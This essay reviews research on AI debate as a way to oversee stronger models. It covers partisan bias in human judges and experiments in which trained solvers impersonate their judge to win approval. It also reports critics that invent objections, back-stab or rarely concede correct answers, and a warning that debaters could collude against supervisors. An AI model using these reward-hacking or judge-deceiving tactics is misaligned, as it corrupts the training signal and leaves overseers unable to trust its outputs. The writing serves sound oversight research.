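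In Sierra Leone, debates moved some votes even though 89% of voters in the exit poll had chosen the party historically associated with their ethnic group. But voters' loyalties visibly affected whose votes moved.

| Voters' traditional loyalty | Share of voters | Change in votes for the debate winner | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the winner's party | 81% | +1.6 points | ±3 |
| To neither main party | 12% | +10.1 points | ±16 |
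| To a rival party | 7% | +10.6 points | ±15 |

Most people in the first row were going to vote for the winner anyway, so few of them could switch to him. The other two estimates are too uncertain to show that loyal opponents changed sides, and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. In the one constituency where the audience thought an outsider had beaten the local favourite, the outsider's vote rose by 19 points, but the margin of error was again larger than the effect.

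In the example of the voter who averages what she hears, loyalty works like a bonus for her own party's candidate. With a bonus of one point, even the poorly informed voter stays with him, because his 7.5 beats the rival's 7. The rival would have needed a performance worth more than 10.5 to win her over, and the scale stops at ten. So loyal listeners may change their minds only if they know little about the other side and have just seen it do unexpectedly well. Well-informed loyalists, who make up much of the audience for a presidential debate, may have no reason to change theirs. In Le Pennec and Pons's data, strong partisans change their minds less over a campaign than other voters do, and Americans less than voters in the other countries.

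This explanation fits both studies, but neither tests it, which would require comparing voters who differ only in how much they know or how loyal they are. The studies also differ in other ways, since the Sierra Leonean audiences watched in a crowd and then received extra visits from candidates. If the explanation is right, a debate is most likely to persuade a judge who is new to the subject. A specialist who has spent years on one side of a controversy would be harder to persuade, however good the debaters are.

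### Do partisans believe their wrong answers?

When a listener loyal to one side sticks to a wrong answer after a debate, she may believe it, or she may have learned that it is wrong but not want to say so. Political scientists have tried to find out which by paying people for accurate answers. Payment gives people no new information, so if they change an answer because of it, they cannot have firmly believed that answer.

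In *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015), national samples of Americans answered questions about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol. George W. Bush, a Republican, was president, so overly optimistic answers favored the Republicans and overly pessimistic ones usually favored the Democrats. The researchers measured partisan bias as the share of errors that favored a person's own party minus the share that favored the other party. This bias was 11.5 points when people were not paid and 6.1 points when they received one or two dollars for each correct answer.

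Paying people about the price of a cup of coffee removed about half of the bias, but the share of correct answers rose only from 32.3% to 36.5%. A second treatment, used in 2008, separates honesty from accuracy even more clearly. Instead of paying people, the researchers told one group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research.

| 2008 survey | Errors flattering own party | Correct answers | Errors flattering the other party | Bias |
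|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

The appeal removed about two-thirds of the bias but barely changed how often people were right, because they made fewer errors that favored their own party and more that favored the other. Anyone who judged a debate by whether it brought Democrats and Republicans closer together would count this as a success, even though the group knew no more than before.

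Payment and appeals worked on people who knew a lot about politics and had no visible effect on those who knew little. This is consistent with informed partisans having held back what they knew, and also with Caplan's idea of rational irrationality, in which people drop a pleasant belief once they stand to lose something by holding it. But Prior and colleagues point out that people who don't know the answer may guess along party lines because it is quick, and that payment may just persuade them to think for longer. Such guessing would be careless rather than insincere, and the experiment does not distinguish it from holding back a known answer.

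Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Suppose a question has four possible answers and a correct one pays a dollar. A partisan with no idea expects 25 cents from any guess, so she may as well pick the one that flatters her party, even if the satisfaction is worth only three cents to her. If "don't know" pays 30 cents, she does better to choose that, because the flattering guess is worth only 28 cents to her. In two experiments, small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs may be more illusory than real, and that people often recognise their own ignorance. Part of the gap therefore closes because people admit they don't know, rather than because they find the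 right answer.

Results from the debating tournaments seem to contradict this. At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in debaters' estimates of how often their side would win in other rooms fell from 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, but that could be chance.

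The two results conflict less than they seem to. The American surveys compared a small payment with none, while every debater already had some money at stake. A small payment may be enough to stop people from saying things they don't believe. Any gap that remained would then reflect sincere beliefs, which a larger prize would not change. The debaters also had a reason to be sincerely mistaken, because in preparing they had thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for about 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in the debaters' predictions about other rooms.

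If this is right, a loyal judge's wrong verdict is partly a public show of support, which a modest payment or even a polite request might remove, and partly a real belief, which only evidence could change. Both parts do the same damage to an AI system that trains on the verdict. The show of support may also depend on what the judge has in mind. Prior and colleagues added a reference to President Bush to each question for half of the people in the 2008 survey. Payments and appeals had about half as much effect on these people, although the difference could be due to chance. A debater could try to keep a judge loyal simply by repeatedly mentioning which side the answer helps.

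## What debaters learn when they are rewarded for winning

A debater can learn, without understanding party loyalty, that mentioning a political party sways the judge. If it mentions one by accident and wins, training makes such mentions more common, along with sound refutations, long critiques and anything else that tends to precede a win. Whether the debater becomes honest depends on which of these habits works best on the judge it trains against.

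### Rare errors that a debater can find

Irving and colleagues expected honesty to win because a liar has to defend every part of a false account. Sceptics reply that a liar needs only one part that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a debate halves a large question eight times, as in the example of the false sum, and ends at one of 256 small questions. The judge has a 1% chance of being wrong about each, independently of the others. If debates ended at a random small question, she would give the wrong verdict 1% of the time. But the chance that she is wrong about at least one of the 256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

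A liar who knows where that error is can put its falsehood there and tell the truth everywhere else. The honest opponent correctly pursues the false half in every round, which leads the judge to the one question she will get wrong. Even if everything Alice says is true, a dishonest Bob can win by choosing the halves that lead to a question on which the judge will wrongly rule against Alice. To keep the chance of any such error below 5%, the judge could be wrong about only one small question in 5,000.

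This is a worst case. It assumes that the debater can find the judge's error and make a false answer depend on it. The error must also be systematic, since a debater cannot predict a random one. But training involves thousands of debates before the same judge, which gives debaters plenty of chances to find a mistake she always makes.

Carro and colleagues report that *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that juries could reduce the risk. In the abstract of the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us*, Voudouris (2026) describes debaters steering arguments towards the judge's "cognitive blind spots".

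A stake can create such a blind spot even if it affects only one small question. Suppose a scientist judges a debate about a drug, and one of the 256 small questions is whether her own early study was sound. Even if she judges the other 255 perfectly, a debater who knows about her stake can make the whole case for the drug depend on her study.

Testing the judge beforehand may not reveal the problem. Suppose she answers 99% of an auditor's 1,000 ordinary questions correctly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, points out that trained debaters may lead judges to a strange set of questions, most of which fall within the 1% she gets wrong. The designer can see those questions by reading the debates, but still has to assume that the judge answers them well.

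Irving's partial remedy lets Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, such as 1%. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they fell. The researcher Wei Dai objected that if the 1% is a share of all possible questions, Bob could overrule every answer that matters to Alice's case, because any one debate concerns only a tiny fraction of them. He also asked how anyone would measure a judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving suggested raising Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. The allowance would then depend on how much overruling the system can tolerate while remaining useful, so it could still be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

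### When an honest opinion is a poor reward

A judge with no blind spots may still train debaters badly if she votes for the side she believes. Early in training, neither debater is reliable. If Bob catches Alice in a false statement, he shows that she is careless, but his own answer may still be wrong. The judge may therefore not reward Bob for a good refutation, which leaves him little reason to learn how to make one.

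Once the debaters are skilled, one of them can be caught in a false statement and still win. Suppose Alice answers first and is right in 95% of debates, and the judge knows it. Bob now shows that one of Alice's supporting statements is false. If Alice makes such a slip in 10% of the debates where her answer is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, the judge should still think there is a 76% chance that her answer is right. The judge therefore rules for Alice, who receives no penalty for the false statement.

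The judge could instead accept every claim that nobody refutes, but then debaters would compete for the last word. The theorists solve this by having the judge rule only on the small claim where the debaters end up disagreeing. This rewards Bob for finding the false statement, but the judge has to follow the rule even when she thinks the losing side has the right answer.

Kenton and colleagues ran into a version of this difficulty. Their judge model had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of how good her reasoning was. Even after finding a mistake in the reasoning, the judge might have to solve the problem itself to tell whether the answer was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this is much harder than confirming a single error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

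### A model that learned to impersonate its judge

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence so far that an opponent can keep a model honest during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The larger model started slightly below that score but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

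Some runs trained the model only as a solver and rewarded it for winning the judge's approval. Other runs added a critic, played by the same model. Another run rewarded the solver for matching the reference answers, to estimate how well it could do with perfect supervision.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on held-back problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
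| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge working alone and the reference answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important, because without reference answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and when to stop.

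Judge hacking was tracked by measuring the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. The solver had learned to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge or a critic, as if someone had already checked the work. About 90% of its solutions included such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer and the solver did not impersonate a judge or critic, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

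The reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak overstates how certain the two-point gain is. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues say makes the probability too high. They also combined four debate runs with different word limits and instructions, and compared them with three runs of the solver alone. The collapse in accuracy without a critic is harder to dismiss, because it happened in every setup they tried.

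Tricks that fool the judge may well carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical techniques, which often apply only to certain problems. Kenton and colleagues found support for this when they trained on a fifth of the data. The model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the one rewarded by the judge lost less of its ability to win approval. A model could therefore learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on only a few problems.

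### Rewards outweigh instructions

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to answer wrongly. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. Its best accuracy was close to that of a solver with normal instructions.

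That is good news about the solver, but the same pressure made the critic less honest. Its usual instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm any correct solution. Early in training it often did. But it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A critic with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

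By then, the critic mostly used two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, which convinced the judge, and it quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

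Some researchers who train a solver against a critic defend the critic's role by comparing it to a defence lawyer's, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Only the solver's first answer matters after training, so they can accept a critic that lies as long as the solver learns to be correct. This is a more modest aim than the original hope that debate would make honesty the winning strategy for both sides.

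### How a dishonest critic can still train a good solver

Training compares the rewards for several attempts at the same problem, so a solver's correct attempts need to win more often than its wrong ones. The overall number of wins matters much less. The invented figures below show how different kinds of critic affect the gap between those two win rates.

| Critic | Judge accepts a correct solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Advantage of being correct |
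|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Finds real mistakes | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Attacks everything equally | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Always wins | 0% | 0% | None |

A critic that attacks everything makes the judge reject half of all correct solutions, yet correct solutions keep the same advantage as with no critic, so the solver can still improve. But if the critic wins every time, no attempt earns a reward and the solver has nothing to learn from.

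This explains why accuracy collapsed in the early runs, when the critic won almost every round with long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that increased with the number of words over the limit. The solver's accuracy stayed stable under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes came close to winning every round again.

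Limits of this kind leave less room for explanation and work only against a bias the designer has noticed. Excessive length is easy to see and count, but a designer might not notice a critic exploiting the judge's respect for a certain style of proof. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters.

They also tested whether the critic could learn to tell the truth persuasively. They kept the solver fixed and used the reference answers to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Perhaps the judge was too hard to sway, or its votes were too erratic to learn from.

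### Critics that praised a solution before attacking it

A smaller experiment from the same year shows a critic hacking the judge more openly. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to write and criticise solutions to difficult school competition problems. The main judge was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

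The solver's accuracy on new problems rose throughout training. It ended up more accurate than a solver trained in consultancy but less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. In the version with four speeches, however, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab strategy. They blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and always gave it the last word. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, was also swayed by these tactics, but more slowly.

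Critics that were not trained to win also invent objections, but much less often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used untrained critics, reports fabricated objections at rates of 0.8% to 1.7% on visual puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming tasks. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model, task and format, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong solutions, whereas the trained critic of Wells and colleagues pushed its judge into rejecting correct ones.

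The improvement in the solver's accuracy is weak evidence by itself. The graphs show only one training run for each method, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on the ones for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model had already nearly mastered the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write before answering, so some of the gain may come from learning to work within that limit.

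The two experiments had different results on whether debate keeps the judge reliable, but both show that a solver can improve while its critic learns to mislead. Kenton and colleagues used a harder task, a more capable judge and tight word limits, any of which might explain why their judge stayed more reliable. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, their critic also began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem.

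When the solver could reply to the critic, the weakened judge's verdicts were more accurate, and the solver became nearly as accurate as with the normal judge. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic. An extra speech can evidently improve verdicts even when both sides argue badly, perhaps because a judge who hears two conflicting rants has to look at the mathematics.

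### What makes a judge easy to fool

Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. If the gap between them matters more than the judge's own ability, each new generation of models will need better judges. But if the judge's own ability matters more, a designer can test a judge once and have a fair idea of how well it will resist hacking.

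Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tried to separate these explanations by training small Qwen models against various judges on primary-school arithmetic problems, with no critic to argue back. The table covers a solver with 0.5 billion parameters. Its third column shows how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had moved from its starting level towards 100%.

| Judge | Steps to reach 30% of the way | Final distance moved | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
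|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 14 | 98% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17 | 82% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49 | 37% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 23 | 67% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 17 | 85% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The smallest judge came to accept almost every answer, although fewer than one in ten was correct. Average accuracy rose by at most four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings of solver and judge. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the 1.5-billion-parameter solver's accuracy by 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter solver made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers, but it didn't get much worse, whereas it did under the weaker judges. Wang compares this pattern to Zhou's (2026) result in *More Convincing,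 Not More Correct*.

The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the solver correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge accepted the answer. Debate could catch a mistake like this, because a critic would need only one line to expose it.

Wang's comparisons favour the judge's own ability, rather than its advantage over the solver, as the explanation. The 3-billion judge had a bigger advantage over the 0.5-billion solver than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion solver, yet it reached the 30% mark 2.6 times sooner. Across the twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end. But twelve pairings are too few to rule out the judge's advantage as the explanation. All but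 one of the judges were also at least as large as the solver, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that matters most for debate, in which the judge is far weaker than the debaters.

Size is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters finished between 37% and 85% of the way towards accepting every wrong answer. A designer would learn more by testing candidate judges on right and wrong solutions before training, though this assumes that the wrong solutions used resemble those a trained model will produce.

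### Does the opponent need to learn?

Designers could avoid teaching a critic to bluff if an untrained critic protected the judge just as well, but the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than using no critic. They conclude that training both together is essential.

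Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and keeping the one most likely to win. With a judge alone, choosing among more answers raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Also choosing the critic's best speech brought small gains that were not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having a critic at all. However, this method can pick only from speeches the model already produces, so it could not have discovered a new tactic like the back-stab.

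*Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments* tested another game in which debaters reveal parts of an image. With a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was barely better than averaging the same judge's guesses over random parts of the image. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation without adding much information. When the experimenters trained the judges too, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

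This benefit differs from the one in the theory, where an opponent lets a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability. It fits Kenton and colleagues' results, in which debate mainly prevented a decline. Preventing one is still valuable when the alternative is a model that impersonates its judge in nearly every answer.

All these experiments assume that both debaters are trying to win. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues point out that two models that were already working against their supervisors could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers hope to prevent this by starting debate training before the models are inclined to collude.

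### Persuasive skill and the truth

Debaters can become more persuasive without becoming more misleading. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were optimised to be persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, after a 2023 attempt brought no significant improvement.

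In both studies, the judge could not see the story, so a debater could become more persuasive partly by finding better quotations. The side with the right answer usually has better quotations to find. The mathematics judges could already see everything, so the critic had to point out errors or, if there were none, persuade the judges that some existed.

In *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues asked language models questions of opinion and recorded their initial answers. They then described a judge who disagreed and let the models choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side, although they were more persuasive when they argued for their initial answer. The researchers also note that when the debaters spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second, the same advantage that Wells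 and colleagues' critic exploited.

Debaters who are assigned opposite sides can't choose their answers to suit the judge. But debate training of the kind Kenton and colleagues used has to let the solver choose its answer, because that answer is what they want to improve. If the judge has a stake in the outcome, the solver could raise its reward by choosing the answer that serves that stake, without bluffing or breaking a word limit. If the stake were large enough, the critic's objections wouldn't prevent this.

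On mathematics problems, the experimenters would notice this because the judge's approval would rise while accuracy fell. But many of the tasks that need debate most, such as open-ended research or weighing conflicting values, have no reference answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise flattering and plausible-sounding arguments on these tasks, and suggest using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of reference answers. If that model shared the judge's bias, it would mark the same wrong answers as correct, so the training would appear to have succeeded.

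## Ways to correct the judge's incentives

A designer who cannot find a judge without a stake can try to reduce the stake's influence. Possible remedies include paying for accuracy, adding more judges, restricting how the judge may weigh arguments and letting people bet on the answer. The effectiveness of each depends on whether the judge lacks knowledge, makes systematic errors, is swayed by style or has a stake in the outcome.

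### Paying for correct verdicts

In the threshold model, a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and ruling for A brings her an extra s. If a correct verdict earns her a instead of 1, she rules for A when

p ≥ (1 − s/a)/2.

With s = 0.6, setting a = 10 raises her threshold from 0.2 to 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a judge with no stake. She will then rule against her own belief only when the debate has left her almost undecided.

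But the person paying her has to know which verdicts are correct. If he can check only one in ten, a payment of 10 is worth 1 on average, and the threshold falls back to 0.2. He could instead pay 100 for each verdict that passes a check, which restores the threshold to 0.47 and costs no more on average than paying 10 for every correct verdict. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes schemes like this, which score raters against ground truth on a small fraction of questions. Infrequent checks can work as long as the judge cannot tell which verdicts he will be able to check.

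The judge can often tell that her ruling won't be checked on the questions that most need oversight, because nobody has reference answers for them. She can rule honestly on competition mathematics, collect every bonus, and still rule in her own interest on open-ended research. A larger bonus wouldn't change how she rules on the research, because she doesn't expect anyone to find out whether she was right. Fines for lying debaters have the same limitation. Sometimes the truth comes out later, as when a drug fails its trial, and the designer can withhold payment until then, but a system in training can't wait two years for its reward.

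Where verdicts can be checked, paying a judge for accuracy reduces the effect of a stake in the outcome and gives the judge a reason to read carefully. It helps much less when the judge is sincerely mistaken. In Prior and colleagues' surveys, most answers were wrong even when people were paid for accuracy. A judge who lacks a fact, or who mistakes a long argument for a strong one, doesn't know what to change to earn the money. Instead of paying an AI judge, its designer can train it to give correct verdicts, but this also requires reference answers.

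### Paying raters to agree

When ground truth is too expensive or nobody has it, a payer can use peer prediction, which *Spot Check Equivalence* defines as rewarding a rater according to the correlation between her reports and those of other raters. The paper points out that several ordinary raters may cost much less than one expert.

The simplest version pays a dollar whenever two raters give the same verdict. It has the same weakness as paying a rater for matching her supervisor's opinion. A rater who has found a flaw that most others will miss earns more by voting with the majority.

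Raters can also agree without judging the arguments. Suppose raters who read a debate carefully are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them will then agree 82% of the time. If all raters instead vote for whichever side wrote more, they always agree and do less work, but they are right only half the time.

Suppose the payer checks some verdicts and pays a dollar for each of those that is correct. If unchecked verdicts earn a fixed fee, careful reading is worthwhile once he checks 25% of verdicts. If unchecked verdicts earn a dollar for agreement, he must check about 48% before the raters as a group earn more by reading than by all choosing the longer side.

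More refined schemes have the same problem. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under natural conditions, every scheme in a broad class needs more access to ground truth than plain spot-checking does. *Spot Check Equivalence* gives more reason to hope for savings. It rates schemes from 0, no better than paying raters at random, to 1, as good as spot-checking with access to the truth about every task.

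How well agreement among raters indicates accuracy probably depends on what the raters have in common. If their mistakes are unrelated, paying them for agreement can encourage careful reading. If they all prefer long speeches or all gain when the same debater wins, paying for agreement rewards the shared bias and gives any rater without it a reason to imitate it.

### How much a jury adds

A designer can also collect several verdicts and take the majority, without paying anyone to agree. If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time. Majority voting therefore amplifies the judges' shared tendency to be right or wrong, so a debate that slightly misleads most people produces a wrong verdict more often with a jury than with a single judge.

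A jury can reduce the effect of a stake that only one member has. Suppose six of the seven judges are each independently right 60% of the time and the seventh always votes for A. The majority is right 82% of the time when A is right and 54% when B is right. If the two are equally likely, the average is 68%, only three points lower than if no judge had a stake. The seventh judge would be right half the time ruling alone. But if all seven gain when A wins, a larger jury doesn't help.

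Repeated runs of the same AI judge tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, put the same question to the same model several times, with some randomness in its answers, and measured how closely the errors coincided. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the runs are always right or wrong together. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for models in the Qwen3 family and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models.

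Under the formula Yang and colleagues used, a jury of seven judges who are each right 60% of the time is right only 60.4% of the time when the correlation between judges is 0.7, and 60.0% when it is 0.95. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five.

Repeatedly sampling one model is the least promising way to form a jury, but juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, took the five best of 16 small models and tried every jury of three. Voting raised accuracy by just 0.06 percentage points. These judges had the reference answer and were already about 89% accurate, so the test is weak evidence about harder questions. When the models discussed their verdicts before deciding, accuracy fell in every configuration tested.

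### Panels that have read a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and of AI models on their science and technology questions. The human discussion groups had two to four members and a neutral coordinator, and talked for three to ten minutes. In other groups, one person discussed the debate with two AI models. For the voting results, the researchers combined verdicts that people had given individually.

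| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| People, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People, discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People with two AI models, discussion | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
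| Seven judges drawn from five AI models, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Most of the human panels' gain came from the debate rather than the voting. The people whose verdicts went into the votes were individually right 61.3% of the time after reading, so a simple majority added about one point. Weighting votes by confidence added nearly three more, but the percentages fit a total of 72 groups, which would make that lead only two groups. AISI lists confidence weighting among its open questions, and this result is at best an early sign that it helps. A judge with a stake in the outcome could also give her vote more weight by claiming to be certain.

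In a harder test with AI panels, the researchers again assigned true or false general beliefs to the judges, so that each belief had a one-judge majority in half of the panels. Discussion among copies of one model mostly made judges conform. In panels of three, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the minority gave way 53.8% of the time and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

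Discussion gave the correct view no advantage in panels of seven copies of the same model. Minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion there favored the right answer. The judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and assigned demographic persona, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels.

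Juries help with random mistakes, and with systematic errors, tastes in style or stakes in the outcome that most members do not share. Going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any procedure. A designer would do better to look for judges who make different mistakes, which requires testing them on questions with known answers.

### Rules about which replies count

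A designer can also decide in advance how the judge must weigh the arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a question that depends on five equally important facts, each of which favours one side. The right answer is the side that at least three facts favour. Two debaters know all five facts, but the judge has time to hear only two arguments. A debater can reveal a fact that helps him but cannot invent one. The designer wants a rule that gives the wrong verdict in as few as possible of the 32 combinations of facts.

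| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| A single speaker wins by showing any two facts in his favour | 10 |
| A single speaker wins by showing two of the first three facts, or both of the last two | 4 |
| Both debaters speak at once, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater speaks and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

Under the best rule for replies, a debater who presents the first fact loses only if his opponent answers with the second. If the opponent answers with the third, the judge must still rule against the opponent, although each side has shown one fact. The opponent would have used the second fact if it had favoured him, so the judge can infer that it favours the first debater. The first debater then has two of the three known facts on his side and, in Glazer and Rubinstein's calculation, a 75% chance of being right.

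People seem to expect something like this in simple cases. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another. The opponent had quoted an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with a report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday, though neither day mattered more. Skipping Wednesday, the nearer day, looks like an admission that it favours the other side.

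But the best rule is hard to apply because it specifies which replies count for each of the five facts. A simpler rule might divide the facts into a group of two and a group of three and require a reply from the same group. This rule gives the wrong verdict in seven cases, while the best rule for a single speaker uses the same two groups and is wrong in only four. Adding an opponent can therefore make verdicts worse if the judge has only a crude rule for weighing the reply.

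Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that makes no mistakes. The first debater names three facts that he says favour him, and the second wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. Glazer and Rubinstein set this rule aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but it probably matters more for AI debate than their main result. It works like the halving game, since the first debater has to commit to his claims before his opponent chooses which one to challenge.

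These rules mainly help a judge who lacks knowledge and has little time to acquire it, but they could also restrain a judge with a stake in the verdict. If a published rule determines the verdict from what the debaters have shown, a supervisor who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether the judge followed the rule. That protection disappears when the judge has to decide whether an argument is any good, as she does in most debates in ordinary language.

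### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Ordinary language also lets a debater avoid committing to anything. In 2019 a team at OpenAI held debates between people about physics puzzles, aiming for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that informal debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the meaning of a word partway through.

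One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't necessarily make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by switching to the meaning that made it true.

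The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a claim, before it knew which step would be attacked. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion about the overflow. If it says the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. A debater can also question several copies and quote any contradiction to the judge.

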